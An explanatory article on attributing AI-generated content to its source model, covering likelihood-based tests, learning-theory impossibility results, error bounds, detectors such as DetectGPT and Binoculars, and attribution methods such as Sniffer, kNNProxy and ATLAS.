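# Tracing AI-generated content to its source model when many comparable models exist

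## What it means to trace content to a model

Model attribution is the task of identifying which AI model, called the source model, produced a given text, image, recording or video. It goes further than AI detection, the better-known task of telling machine-made content from human work. Its difficulty depends largely on how many other models could have produced nearly the same content, and that number is growing fast.

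People trace content to a model for different reasons. An investigator looking into a disinformation campaign wants to know whose service wrote the posts, since that company may hold the account records. A lab that suspects a rival of copying its model wants proof. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of tracing methods, covers both uses and adds oversight, since tying a harmful output to one model shows which model to fix. In *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026) also foresee using attribution to collect royalties on the images a model produces. Regulators are interested because some laws require companies to mark or disclose AI-generated content.

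Publishers often need to know only whether AI wrote a text, and even trying to answer that can go badly. In May 2026 critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of having used AI. Granta, the magazine that had published the story, asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude whether AI had written it, and was widely mocked for doing so. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, report that the winner was cleared of misconduct. They also argue that Granta was only a few months early in asking a chatbot, because the newest models now detect AI text about as well as specialised software does.

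### How a language model writes

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, short chunks that are often a whole word or a piece of one. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, based on the prompt and the tokens written so far. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw.

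Because a model draws each token at random, it can give different answers to the same prompt, and two models can write the same sentence. But the two models will usually have given that sentence different probabilities. Suppose a reply has three tokens. Model A gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, and model B gave them 0.25, 0.4 and 0.2. The products are 0.04 for A and 0.02 for B, so either model could have written the reply, but A was twice as likely to produce it.

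For a whole page the product becomes too small to handle, so researchers add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. The sum is the text's log-likelihood, which they often divide by the number of tokens to get an average. In the example, the totals are −3.22 for A and −3.91 for B, and the averages are −1.07 and −1.30. Values closer to zero mean the text is more probable. An average gap of 0.02 per token is negligible in one sentence, but over 500 tokens it adds up to 10, which makes the text about 22,000 times more probable under one model than under the other.

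This suggests a rule, which Pang and colleagues state formally: given an output *y* and a prompt *x*, choose the candidate model *M* for which P(*y* | *M*, *x*) is highest. In practice, the investigator seldom has the prompt, and many companies do not reveal their models' probabilities. The rule also treats every candidate as equally likely before the text is examined, although a chatbot with a billion users is a more likely source than an obscure one.

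When the model's probabilities are unavailable, tracing can still rely on the natural fingerprint, a statistical trace that a model leaves in its output without anyone adding it. In text, it may consist of favourite words, long answers, many headings or a habitual way of opening a reply. In images, it consists of fine, invisible pixel patterns, which Livne and colleagues compare to the noise pattern a camera's sensor leaves in its photographs.

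### How models come to resemble each other

The public can use a closed model only through its developer's own services. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers set during training. Open-weight is a weaker term than open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source asks for.

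Anyone who has downloaded a model can train it further on new data, producing a fine-tuned variant that may differ from its parent a great deal or hardly at all. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs, without needing the other's weights, and the trained model can pick up the other's style along with its skills. When Desai and colleagues asked leading models to name the lab behind a text, the models usually attributed the writing of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude, and that of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models to OpenAI's GPT. The researchers think distillation may explain these errors.

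### AI or not, which lab, which family, which version

Tracing content to its source can mean answering any of four questions: whether an AI produced it and, if so, which lab made the model (such as Anthropic), which family it belongs to (such as Claude Opus), and which version it is (such as Claude Opus 5.5). Success at one level is weak evidence of success at the next. In experiments by Desai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 98% of the texts that came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For texts from the other eight labs, no model tested named the right lab more than 35% of the time. Partial answers are also possible. Claude Fable 5.2 could tell that a text came from some open-weight model more easily than it could name the lab.

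Detection also differs from attribution in that it relies on features AI outputs share, while attribution relies on features that distinguish one model from the rest. Livne and colleagues point out that the shared features become less reliable as image generators improve, whereas a trace peculiar to one generator only has to be stable to be useful for attribution.

It can be unclear whether a text is AI-generated, because a person may supply the ideas and a model the wording, or the reverse. In their test collections, Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, however light the edit. In the lightest version of one collection, the model changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram, a commercial detector, applies the label "AI-assisted" only above a certain amount of editing. Two reliable detectors can therefore label the same lightly polished essay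 differently. If one model drafted a text and another polished it, the text has two source models.

### A list of candidates or a single suspect

Most experiments use closed-set attribution, in which the method chooses from a fixed list of models known to include the source. The method always names a model from the list, so if the real source is missing, the answer will be wrong and nothing in it will show the error.

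In open-set attribution, the source may not be among the candidate models, so "unknown" has to be a possible answer. This is much closer to an investigator's situation, but variants of known models make it hard. When Livne and colleagues tested their image classifier on generators that were not in its training data, it did worst at rejecting fine-tuned variants of known generators, confidently attributing their images to a related generator from the training set.

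A different task is to check whether one particular model wrote a text. The investigator does not need a list of candidate models, but still needs some idea of what other models would have written, because a text that fits the suspected model well may fit a dozen related models equally well.

### What the investigator holds

Methods differ above all in what they require the investigator to have.

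| What the investigator has | What it makes possible | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The content alone | A search for natural fingerprints | Editing and paraphrasing weaken them |
| The right to query a suspect model | Fresh outputs to compare with the content; test questions | The developer can change or withdraw the model |
| The model's weights | An exact log-likelihood for the text | Closed labs keep their weights private |
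| A mark in the content | A direct reading of where it came from | Someone must have added the mark, and it must have survived |
| A company's records | A search for the output in the logs | The company must have kept them and agree, or be forced, to search |

Generated content can be marked with a watermark, a hidden statistical signal that the developer adds during generation, or with signed metadata, an attached, cryptographically signed record of how the file was made. A planted fingerprint, by contrast, is a secret response that an owner trains into a model so that they can later recognise the model by giving it a particular prompt. It identifies a model that someone is running, but it can't show which model wrote a given paragraph.

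Pang and colleagues divide tracing methods into those that add a marker beforehand and those that infer the source afterwards. Markers give explicit answers but require changes to how the model is trained or run. Inference works on existing content but gives only probabilities. Livne and colleagues note that most images in circulation carry no watermark, so their source can only be inferred.

Researchers call a method white-box if it needs the model's internals and black-box if it does not. Livne and colleagues use "black-box" for the strictest case, in which the investigator has only the image, while other authors also use it when the investigator can query the model without limit.

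The company that runs a closed model may be able to look up a text in its records. But the developer of an open-weight model has no log of text generated on somebody's own computer, so it can't identify the user even if the text is correctly traced to its model.

### How to read a score

Tracing methods are usually scored by accuracy, the share of test items for which the method names the right source. Accuracy means little unless it is compared with the score from random guessing. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise the writing of eight models from eight different families and reached 81.4%, where guessing would have scored 12.5%. Their classifiers for telling apart two models of Meta's Llama family scored between 61% and 72%, depending on the pair, where guessing would have scored 50%. The first result covers 79% of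 the distance from guessing to perfect accuracy, and the Llama results cover between 23% and 44%.

An accuracy of 90% among fifty candidates is a very different result from 90% among five. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time among fifty and 20% among five, and every added candidate is another opportunity for error. Suppose a method ranks the true source above any single wrong candidate 97.4% of the time, and suppose these comparisons are independent. Against four wrong candidates, it finds the source 90% of the time (0.974 to the fourth power). Against forty-nine, it succeeds just over 27% of the time. To reach 90% among fifty, it would have to get 99.8% of its comparisons right. Real comparisons are not independent, so accuracy could fall more or less steeply than this. Closely related models cause most of the errors, and five nearly identical candidates can be harder to tell apart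 than fifty dissimilar ones.

Accuracy figures also hide the most damaging error, false attribution, which means naming a model or lab that did not produce the content. Desai and colleagues argue similarly that, in detection, accusing an innocent writer is far worse than missing an AI text. They therefore report false accusations separately, and found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents. Attribution studies should do the same, and should also consider how rare the suspect model's texts are. Suppose a suspect model wrote 100 of 10,000 texts. A method that recognises 95% of those and wrongly attributes 2% of the others to the suspect will flag 95 texts correctly and 198 incorrectly. About two-thirds of its accusations would be false, even though most readers would call the method very accurate.

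### Why so many models are now comparable

Fluent prose or working code no longer points to a particular model, because many models can now produce it. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate how many days earlier a publicly available closed model had first matched each open-weight one. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

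Other measures give somewhat different gaps. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones, so public tests may understate how far open models are behind.

All of these numbers measure ability, and two equally able models can still write in recognisably different ways. A small gap in ability leaves more candidate models, because an investigator can rarely say that a text is too good to have come from an open-weight model.

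Hugging Face's *Models* page, which lists the models in a widely used public repository, showed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn, 2026), in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, reported from Hugging Face's summer survey that 85.6% of the models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads and that 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. That 1.5% was still about 44,000 of the 2.96 million models then on the site. Download counts are also a poor guide to which model produced a given piece of content, because one person can download an obscure model once and publish a million posts with it.

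Many of the entries are also near-copies. By the end of July 2026 the site held 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, according to the summer survey, as quoted by Constellation Research. On the first page of the October catalogue, one DeepSeek model appeared four times, as the original and as three versions that other people had compressed or stripped of refusals. Another entry, with 1.73 million downloads, had a name that combined Qwen3.8 with Fable, which suggests that an outside developer took Alibaba's model and added something derived from Anthropic's. A method that attributed this model's output to Alibaba would be right about the base model but wrong about who made this version.

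## What mathematics says about identifying a model from its output

Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2024) argue in *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* that no method could tell all models apart because so many are near-copies of each other. When they published the work in *PLOS Complex Systems* in February 2026, they still called attribution in realistic settings "provably impossible, even with unlimited data". Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025) prove in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* that if the investigator knows the probability each candidate model assigns to a text, the risk of naming the wrong model shrinks exponentially as the text gets longer. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about how the investigator obtains the text.

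### Gold's guessing game

The impossibility results come from a branch of computer science that treats a language as a set of strings. Cebrian and colleagues take a model's language to be everything it could write. Attribution then becomes a guessing game that E. Mark Gold devised in the 1960s to study how anyone could learn a language from examples alone. As Li, Raman and Tewari (2024) describe it in *Generation through the lens of learning theory*, an adversary secretly picks a language from a known collection and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses the language but is never told whether the guess is right.

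Gold called a collection of languages identifiable in the limit if some learner can always eventually identify the language an adversary picks, however the adversary orders its strings. The modern definition, set out in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), requires that after some step the learner's guess is correct and never changes. The learner need not know when it has reached that step.

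Some very simple collections of languages cannot be learned. One example uses strings made only of the letter x. One language holds the strings of at most one letter, another those of at most two, and so on for every number. A final language holds strings of every length. Suppose the adversary has revealed strings of up to 40 letters. If the learner guesses "every length" and the truth is "at most 40", no later string will expose the mistake, because the larger language contains everything in the smaller one. If the learner guesses "at most 40" and the truth is "every length", a string of 41 letters will reveal the mistake, but the learner must then choose between "at most 41" and "every length".

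In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections of languages a learner can identify. Each language must have a "tell-tale", a finite set of its strings that no strictly smaller language in the collection contains all of. Once the learner has seen a language's tell-tale, it can safely guess that language, because some later string will contradict the guess if it is wrong. In the x example, "every length" has no tell-tale, because any finite set of its strings also belongs to the smaller language whose limit is the length of the longest string in the set.

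Cebrian and colleagues apply this to four kinds of candidate list.

| Candidates | Identifiable in the limit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitely many models, each a plain set of strings | No | The sets can nest, as in the x example |
| Infinitely many models with probabilities | No | Plain sets are a special case of this |
| Finitely many models, each a plain set of strings | Yes | Each has a tell-tale: one string missing from each smaller rival |
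| Finitely many models with probabilities | Not always | Two models can write the same strings at different rates |

The results for infinite lists apply only weakly to real models. If a list contains every finite language and no others, a learner can identify any language on it by always guessing exactly the strings seen so far. Identification is no longer guaranteed if the list also includes a language that all those finite ones approach. To construct such a list from language models, Cebrian and colleagues assume that someone can fine-tune a model on any finite set of texts until it writes only those texts. Ordinary fine-tuning makes some texts more likely and others less likely, but it hardly ever makes a text impossible.

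The positive result for finite lists is of little practical help for the same reason. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible next token, unless the software around it cuts off the unlikely ones. Nearly all models can therefore write nearly every text, which makes them the same language when treated as plain sets of strings. They differ in how often they write each text, so the relevant case is a finite list of models with probabilities.

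### Two models that differ only in frequency

Cebrian and colleagues' own theorem concerns this case. They construct two models that write only strings of the letter x, and both can write a string of any length. The balanced model writes a string of *n* letters with probability 0.75/2ⁿ if *n* is odd and 1.5/2ⁿ if it is even. The odd-heavy model uses 1.25/2ⁿ for odd lengths and 0.5/2ⁿ for even ones. Whichever model is the source, the adversary reveals x, then xx, then xxx and so on. The learner therefore makes the same guesses in both cases, and they must be wrong for one of the two models.

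The proof is correct, but it depends entirely on the adversary's control of the order. If the investigator instead collects strings as the models produce them, 50 samples are enough to separate two models that nobody can identify in Gold's game. The sum of 1/2ⁿ over odd lengths is 2/3, so the balanced model writes an odd-length string 0.75 × 2/3 = 1/2 of the time, and the odd-heavy model 1.25 × 2/3 = 5/6 of the time. The expected number of odd-length strings among 50 is therefore 25 for the balanced model and about 42 for the odd-heavy one. Under the likelihood rule, the investigator chooses the odd-heavy model if 35 or more strings have odd length. This choice is wrong 0.3% of the time when the balanced model is the source and 0.6% of the time when the odd-heavy one is.

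Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that random samples would reveal the difference in frequencies. But they argue that unlimited data is the best case for a defender, so failure there guarantees failure in practice. That does not follow, because fifty random strings contain plenty of information about frequency that the adversary's infinite list lacks. If the balanced model were the source, the adversary could still reveal five odd strings for every even one, and a learner who counted them would become increasingly confident of the wrong answer.

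Cebrian and colleagues make a similar argument from a result by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, who showed that when an adversary picks a language from any countable collection and reveals its strings, an algorithm can learn to produce new strings of that language without ever identifying it. Cebrian and colleagues infer that anyone could end up writing in anyone else's style, leaving nothing to trace. But the algorithm only has to produce strings that belong to the language. It doesn't have to produce them as often as the original source would, and attribution relies on those frequencies.

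Real attackers have some of the adversary's powers. They can tell a model to repeat a dictated text word for word, and the result then carries almost no information about the model. They can also generate many posts and publish only a selection, but this has a limited effect. If an attacker generates fifty posts and publishes the one most likely to mislead, any error that would have occurred with probability *p* occurs with probability at most 50*p*, and a longer text can make up for that increase.

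### Counting the candidates

Cebrian and colleagues also estimate how many models an investigator would have to consider. They took 359 language models and 112 datasets from Ecosystem Graphs, a Stanford catalogue of AI releases, as of January 2025. With C closed models, O open ones and D datasets, their count of candidates is

N = C + O(1 + D).

Each closed model counts once, and each open model counts once as released plus once for every dataset someone could train it further on. The total rises from around ten in 2019 to more than 30,000 by 2025, doubling about every six months. If the count also includes models trained further on two datasets at once, the 2025 figure becomes about a million.

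The figure of 30,000 counts possible fine-tuned variants, not released ones. The catalogue held 359 models, and the rest of the total comes from multiplication. Cebrian and colleagues say that not every combination exists. The catalogue also leaves out most of the models people do release, since Hugging Face alone listed over three million by late October 2026. The figure is still useful as an example of a very long list.

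They also conclude that comparing a text with every model would take too much computing power, but their own figures suggest it is feasible for a single text. The models in the catalogue had about 22 trillion parameters in total. At one operation per parameter per token, which they concede is optimistic, the Frontier supercomputer could score a 100,000-token text under all of them in 1.3 seconds. Even if all 30,000 variants existed and were of average size, this would take under two minutes. Checking everything that Americans generate with AI in a year would take about 200 years, but an investigator with one disputed document would not need to do that.

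### Why longer texts give surer answers

Radvand and colleagues study the situation in which the model itself draws the tokens. Their basic quantity, log-perplexity, is a text's average log-likelihood per token with the sign reversed:

l = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token).

Log-perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the model that scores it. When one source writes the text and another model scores it, the expected log-perplexity is the cross-entropy. If the same model does both, the expected value is the model's entropy, which measures the uncertainty in its next-token predictions.

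Suppose a source model picks each of two words half the time, and another model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. Surprisal is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gives a word, measured in nats. On the source's text, it averages 1.20 nats per word under the other model and 0.69 under the source. The difference, 0.51, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is never negative, so on average no other model predicts a text better than its true source does.

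Averages are only useful if individual texts come close to them. The law of large numbers would ensure this if tokens were independent, but each token in real text depends on those before it. Radvand and colleagues therefore take each token's surprise and subtract the surprise expected at that point, given the preceding text. These remainders, known as martingale differences, average zero whatever the earlier text was, and their sum is rarely far from zero. Radvand and colleagues prove that the probability of a given deviation between log-perplexity and its expected value falls exponentially with the length of the text.

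They build two tests on this. The attribution test needs a list of candidates in two groups, such as the models an employer has banned and those it has approved. It scores the text under every model and attributes it to the group containing the model with the lowest log-perplexity. In the version where token probabilities below 0.001 count as 0.001, the chance of wrongly blaming a banned model is at most

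|A| × exp(−N*s*²/95.4),

where |A| is the number of banned models, N the number of tokens and *s* the minimum gap in expected score between the true source and any model in the other group. With one model on each side and a gap of one nat per token, 440 tokens guarantee an error of at most 1%, and 660 tokens at most 0.1%. Radvand and colleagues say that one nat is the kind of gap commonly found between human and machine writing. Gaps between two language models can be far smaller, and by this formula a gap of 0.1 nats would already call for 44,000 tokens.

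The other test checks a single suspect model and needs no list of candidates. It compares the text's log-perplexity under the suspect with the suspect's own entropy along the same text, and attributes the text to the suspect if the two are close enough. At a gap of one nat, 506 tokens are enough to keep both kinds of error to 1%. The guarantee against false attribution covers only sources whose expected log-perplexity under the suspect differs from the suspect's entropy by at least some minimum, and a different model can fail this condition. For example, if the suspect chooses evenly between two words, the log-perplexity is 0.69 nats whichever word comes up, which equals the suspect's entropy. Text from a model that prefers one of the words nine times out of ten would therefore be attributed to the suspect, however long it was. The attribution test would tell the two models apart if the other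 model was on the list.

Radvand and colleagues also prove that, for two models that draw tokens independently, the false-positive and false-negative rates of any test add up to at least ½ × exp(−N*d*), where N is the number of tokens and *d* is the KL divergence per token. With *d* = 0.02, any test needs at least 196 tokens to bring that sum down to 1%. With *d* = 0.0002, it needs at least about 19,600. If *d* is zero, the models are identical and no test can distinguish them, however long the text.

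### What Radvand and colleagues measured

Radvand and colleagues ran their attribution experiment on four open-weight models: Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 billion), Falcon (7 billion) and Qwen (32 billion). They gave each model the first 30 tokens of each of 500 BBC news articles and 500 Wikipedia paragraphs, and had it write 300-token versions. They then treated each model in turn as the suspected source, with the other three as the alternatives.

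The false positive rate never exceeded 2%. In six of the eight combinations of model and text type, the test missed at most 4% of the suspect's texts. The exception was Llama 3, where it missed 14% of the news texts and 10% of the Wikipedia texts. Radvand and colleagues attribute this to the resemblance between Llama 2 and Llama 3, but that seems to be only part of the explanation. The test assigns every Llama 3 text it misses to another candidate. On news, it wrongly assigned texts to Llama 2 and Falcon at the same rate, 2%, so about half of the missed texts seem to have gone to Falcon, which belongs to a different family.

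In their experiments with the single-suspect test, Radvand and colleagues always used human writing as the alternative to the suspect, although the alternative could be any other source. At a false-positive rate of at most 1%, the test caught between 72% and 100% of the machine texts, depending on the model and the type of text. In most settings, 30 to 150 tokens were enough to reach stable performance. These are good results for AI detection, but they do not show that the test would reject a text written by a sibling of the suspect.

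### How the need for text grows with the number of candidates

The formulas that Radvand and colleagues give are deliberately cautious, and a standard argument gives a better idea of how much text is needed to identify the source among many candidates. Suppose the investigator picks the candidate that gives the text the highest probability. This choice is wrong only if some rival A gives the text at least as much probability as the true source B. The ratio P(A)/P(B) is then at least 1, and so is its square root. For any one rival, the probability of this is at most the average of that square root over the texts that B writes, because a quantity that is never negative reaches 1 with a probability no greater than its average. The average equals the sum of √(P(A) × P(B)) over all possible texts, which measures how much the two models overlap. It is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that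 could never produce the same text.

Now suppose that, at every position in the text, the overlap between the two models' next-token probabilities is at most e^(−*c*). Over *n* tokens the overlap is at most e^(−*nc*), and so is the chance that this rival wins. The number *c* expresses the separation between the models in nats per token. With K candidates there are K − 1 rivals, and adding up their chances gives

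error ≤ (K − 1) × e^(−*nc*), so *n* = ln((K − 1)/error) / *c* tokens are enough.

For the balanced and odd-heavy models, counting each string as one draw, the overlap is 0.934 and *c* is about 0.068. The formula then puts the error after 50 strings at 3.3% at most, while the exact figures were 0.3% and 0.6%, so it overstates the need for text somewhat. For an error of 1% it gives these lengths, in tokens:

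| Candidates | Separation 0.02 | Separation 0.002 | Separation 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 230 | 2,300 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 340 | 3,400 | 34,000 |
| 30,000 | 750 | 7,500 | 75,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 980 | 9,800 | 98,000 |

Identifying the source model takes about 340 tokens, or 250 words, with 10 candidates and about 750 tokens with 30,000. If the 10 candidates were a hundred times more alike, it would take 34,000 tokens, or about 25,000 words. An investigator might collect that much from a large disinformation campaign if all the posts came from the same model. Cebrian and colleagues point out that attackers can prevent this by spreading an operation over many small pieces of content.

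The separation *c* is smaller than the average gap in log-likelihood. When two models differ slightly on most tokens, rather than greatly on a few, the average gap is about four times *c*. Identifying one of ten candidates with an average gap of 0.02 would therefore take about 1,400 tokens instead of 340. For two models with the same gap, Radvand and colleagues' formula gives 1.1 million tokens, compared with about 920 here. Their proof allows for the largest swing that a single token's score could produce, but the difference between two similar models' scores swings much less because they score most tokens almost alike.

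Long lists of candidates make attribution harder mainly because they are likely to include a near-copy of the source. Suppose there are 30,000 candidates, all separated from the source by 0.02 except for one near-copy at 0.0002. After 750 tokens, the near-copy alone contributes 86% to the error bound, and the other candidates together contribute about 1%. Ruling out the near-copy would take about 23,000 tokens, but an investigator who only needs to answer "this model or its near-copy" can stop at 750. Cebrian and colleagues suggest that governments could make attribution easier by limiting how many models are in public use. By this arithmetic, halving the list saves only about 35 tokens at a separation of 0.02, so such a limit would help little unless it removed the near-copies. A watermark instead makes attribution easier by deliberately increasing the separation.

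The separations between actual models can't be derived mathematically. Modarres and colleagues note that earlier studies left it unclear how well identification works as candidate models become more similar, and only measurement can settle that.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The derivation assumes that the investigator can compute each candidate's probability for the text, which is possible for open-weight models. Some companies, including OpenAI and Cohere, offer token probabilities through their programming interfaces, but Anthropic does not for Claude. Radvand and colleagues propose estimating the probabilities by asking the model for the next token many times at each position and counting how often each token appears. With 1,000 draws per position, they came close to the exact method on stories and most news. On Wikipedia-style text, at a false-positive rate of at most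 1%, they caught 50% of Llama 3 texts, compared with 87% using exact probabilities. A 200-token text requires 200,000 draws just to tell a model from a human. Telling two related models apart would require more precise estimates because the gap between them is much smaller.

The list of candidate models must also include the true source. If it doesn't, the closest listed model's lead over the others keeps growing with more text, making the wrong attribution look more certain.

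The calculation also assumes a known prompt, which investigators seldom have. In Radvand and colleagues' experiments, the scoring model was given the same first 30 tokens as the model that wrote the text. If the prompt told the model to write like an angry pensioner and the investigator scores the text without that instruction, the tone will look improbable under every candidate. The effect will differ between candidates and may well exceed a true gap of 0.02 nats per token.

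Finally, the words must be the ones the model chose. Radvand and colleagues tested how editing affects a likelihood-based score on RAID, a public collection of about six million human and machine texts. They were again distinguishing human from machine text, and they used a small stand-in model to compute the score. At a false-positive rate of 5%, they caught 82.5% of unedited machine texts, but only 48.6% after an attacker swapped some words for synonyms.

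## Experiments that compare how likely each model was to write the text

Applying the likelihood rule takes one pass through the text for each candidate model, to compute the probability the model gives to each next token. This doesn't require generating any text. Averages per token are not comparable between models that split words differently. For example, "capybara" may be one token for one model and three for another. For such models, researchers have to compare totals for the whole text or scores for each word.

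Radvand and colleagues' guarantees apply when the investigator has the source model's own probabilities and, ideally, the prompt it was given. Experimenters usually have neither for the most widely used models, and much of the research since 2023 has looked for methods that don't need them.

### Hidden probabilities, unknown prompts and stand-in models

*Glimpse* (2024) estimates the probabilities that a closed model's company doesn't reveal. After the word "President", for example, the company might reveal only that the model gives "Joe" a probability of 0.37, "Biden" 0.24 and "Donald" 0.11. Glimpse then estimates how the model spreads the remaining 0.28 over all other words. The method needs those top values, and *kNNProxy* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI no longer returns the GPT-4 probabilities that Glimpse relied on.

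In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) describe the "capybara problem", which arises when a detector scores a text without its prompt. They asked ChatGPT for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Falcon, which was not given the request, assigned the passage a lower probability than typical human writing, so a simple likelihood test would classify it as human-written.

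Taguchi, Gu and Sakurai (2024), in *The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text*, tried to measure how knowing the prompt affects detection. They had Llama 2 summarise news articles and used GPT-2 to score the summaries and 200 human texts from the same news collection. Their measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen machine text gets a more machine-like score than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Average log-likelihood reached 0.474 without the prompt and 0.998 with it. The second figure is inflated because they supplied the prompt, including the article to be summarised, only when scoring machine texts, and any summary becomes more probable once the scoring model has seen the article. The near-chance result without the prompt is sound evidence, and investigators usually don't have the prompt.

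When the suspected source model is closed, another model has to stand in for it, and a poor stand-in can reverse the result. In an example from Wong and colleagues, Falcon scored two answers to a question about health care in Kenya. It gave the human answer an average log-likelihood of −2.66 and GPT-4's answer −2.71, so the human answer looked slightly more machine-written.

### Scores that detect a machine without identifying it

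Three detectors from 2023 and 2024 use these probabilities. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) observed in *DetectGPT* that small rewrites of a model's text tend to make it less probable under that model, whereas rewrites of human text can move the probability either way. DetectGPT has a second model replace about 15% of the words, two at a time, and repeats this about a hundred times. The score is the log-probability of the original text minus the average log-probability of the rewrites. On news articles by the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX, DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.95, against 0.81 for the best earlier method. It worked best when the model that wrote the text also scored it.

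A hundred rewrites per text is slow. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, replaced them with a single calculation, because the scoring model's probabilities already show which other tokens it could have chosen at each position. The score is

(log-likelihood of the text − expected log-likelihood of random alternatives) / standard deviation of the alternatives.

If the same model generates the alternatives and scores the text, the score's numerator equals the text's log-likelihood plus the model's entropy. Radvand and colleagues' test for a single suspect model compares the same two quantities. Machine texts typically score around 3 and human texts around 0, and computing the score is about 340 times faster than running DetectGPT.

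Binoculars, a detector by Hans and colleagues, uses two closely related models. It divides the text's log-perplexity under one of them by the cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are under the other at the same positions. An unexpected topic raises both numbers, so the ratio stays fairly stable. The capybara passage scored 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classified it as machine text. It detected more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts while misclassifying 0.01% of human ones.

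All three detectors check whether the words are the kind a language model would choose, a trait that models share. In Bao and colleagues' experiments, texts from four different models all scored near 3, and scoring the text with a stand-in for the source model lowered the average AUROC only from 0.989 to 0.968. Because using the wrong model makes so little difference, one scoring model can cover many sources, but the score contains little information about which of them wrote the text. Hans and colleagues describe their own score as a "machine-text detector", which estimates whether some similar model could have written the text.

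Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, tested how much information about a text's source these scores contain. They calculated the scores for texts from five model families and fitted a simple classifier that assigned each text to a family from its score alone. The classifier identified the correct family 44.4% of the time with Fast-DetectGPT's score and 45.6% with Binoculars' score, compared with 20% for guessing. A score can beat guessing because some families write more predictable prose than others, but a single score can't fully separate the families because their ranges overlap.

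### Scoring with several models at once

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Origin Tracing and Detecting of LLMs*, had already found that neither average log-probabilities nor DetectGPT scores could separate texts from several sources. Their own method, Sniffer, scores how likely each word is under four open models (GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and LLaMA) and summarizes the scores in 22 numbers. Four are the models' average scores. Six record, for each pair of models, how often one gives a word a lower probability than the other. The remaining twelve measure how closely each pair's scores rise and fall together. A classifier then learns which pattern of numbers goes with which source.

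Sniffer can identify a source that is not one of its four scoring models. ChatGPT's probabilities were hidden, but its texts still produced a recognisable pattern when the other models scored them. On a test with four groups of AI texts and one of human texts, Sniffer was right 86.0% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a version that used only the averages. But it recognised just 60% of the human texts and attributed the other 40% to AI models.

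Ko and colleagues rebuilt Sniffer with four newer open models, none from the five families they were testing, and it identified the right family 76.0% of the time. A single detection score was far less accurate, which suggests that much of the information about the source lies in the differences between the probabilities that models assign to the same words.

Wong and colleagues' kNNProxy is meant to bring the stand-in's predictions closer to the suspect's. It takes a large sample of the suspect's writing and stores each context with the token that followed it. To score a new text, it finds the stored contexts most similar to the current one (its "nearest neighbours"), checks which tokens came next, and blends those frequencies with the stand-in's own probabilities. In the example about Kenya, this lowered the human answer's score to −3.35 and GPT-4's to −2.99, which put them in the right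 order.

For attribution, Wong and colleagues build one such store for each candidate and choose the candidate under which the text is most probable. The method identified the correct model 84% of the time among GPT-3.5 Turbo, PaLM-2, Claude Instant and Llama 2, compared with 25% for random guessing. It recognised 94% of Llama 2's texts, 88% of PaLM-2's and an average of about 77% for the other two. Some of the test texts had been paraphrased or otherwise altered, which makes the result more impressive. But the stores came from the same benchmark as the test texts, and all four models are several generations old.

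### ATLAS: one adapted model per family

Ko and colleagues' own method, ATLAS (October 2026), applies the likelihood rule to imitations of the candidates. It starts from the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, whose parameters stay fixed during training. For each family, the researchers train a small add-on that makes Qwen better at predicting that family's writing. The add-on uses low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a large matrix inside a model by training two much smaller ones alongside it. All the families share the first small matrix, and each has its own second one. Together with a short learned prefix for each family, the add-ons amount to 0.33% of the model's parameters.

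ATLAS trains each family's add-on only to make that family's texts as probable as possible, not to choose between families. Ko and colleagues argue that a classifier trained to choose can rely on any cue that happens to separate the training texts, even one that disappears when the topic changes.

This design avoids much of the trouble with closed models because it needs only sample texts, not probabilities from the labs. The add-ons are also trained and used without the prompt. A text about an astrophysicist capybara has less probable words under all the add-ons, but ATLAS uses only the differences between them. The add-ons also split the text into the same tokens because they all run on the same base model.

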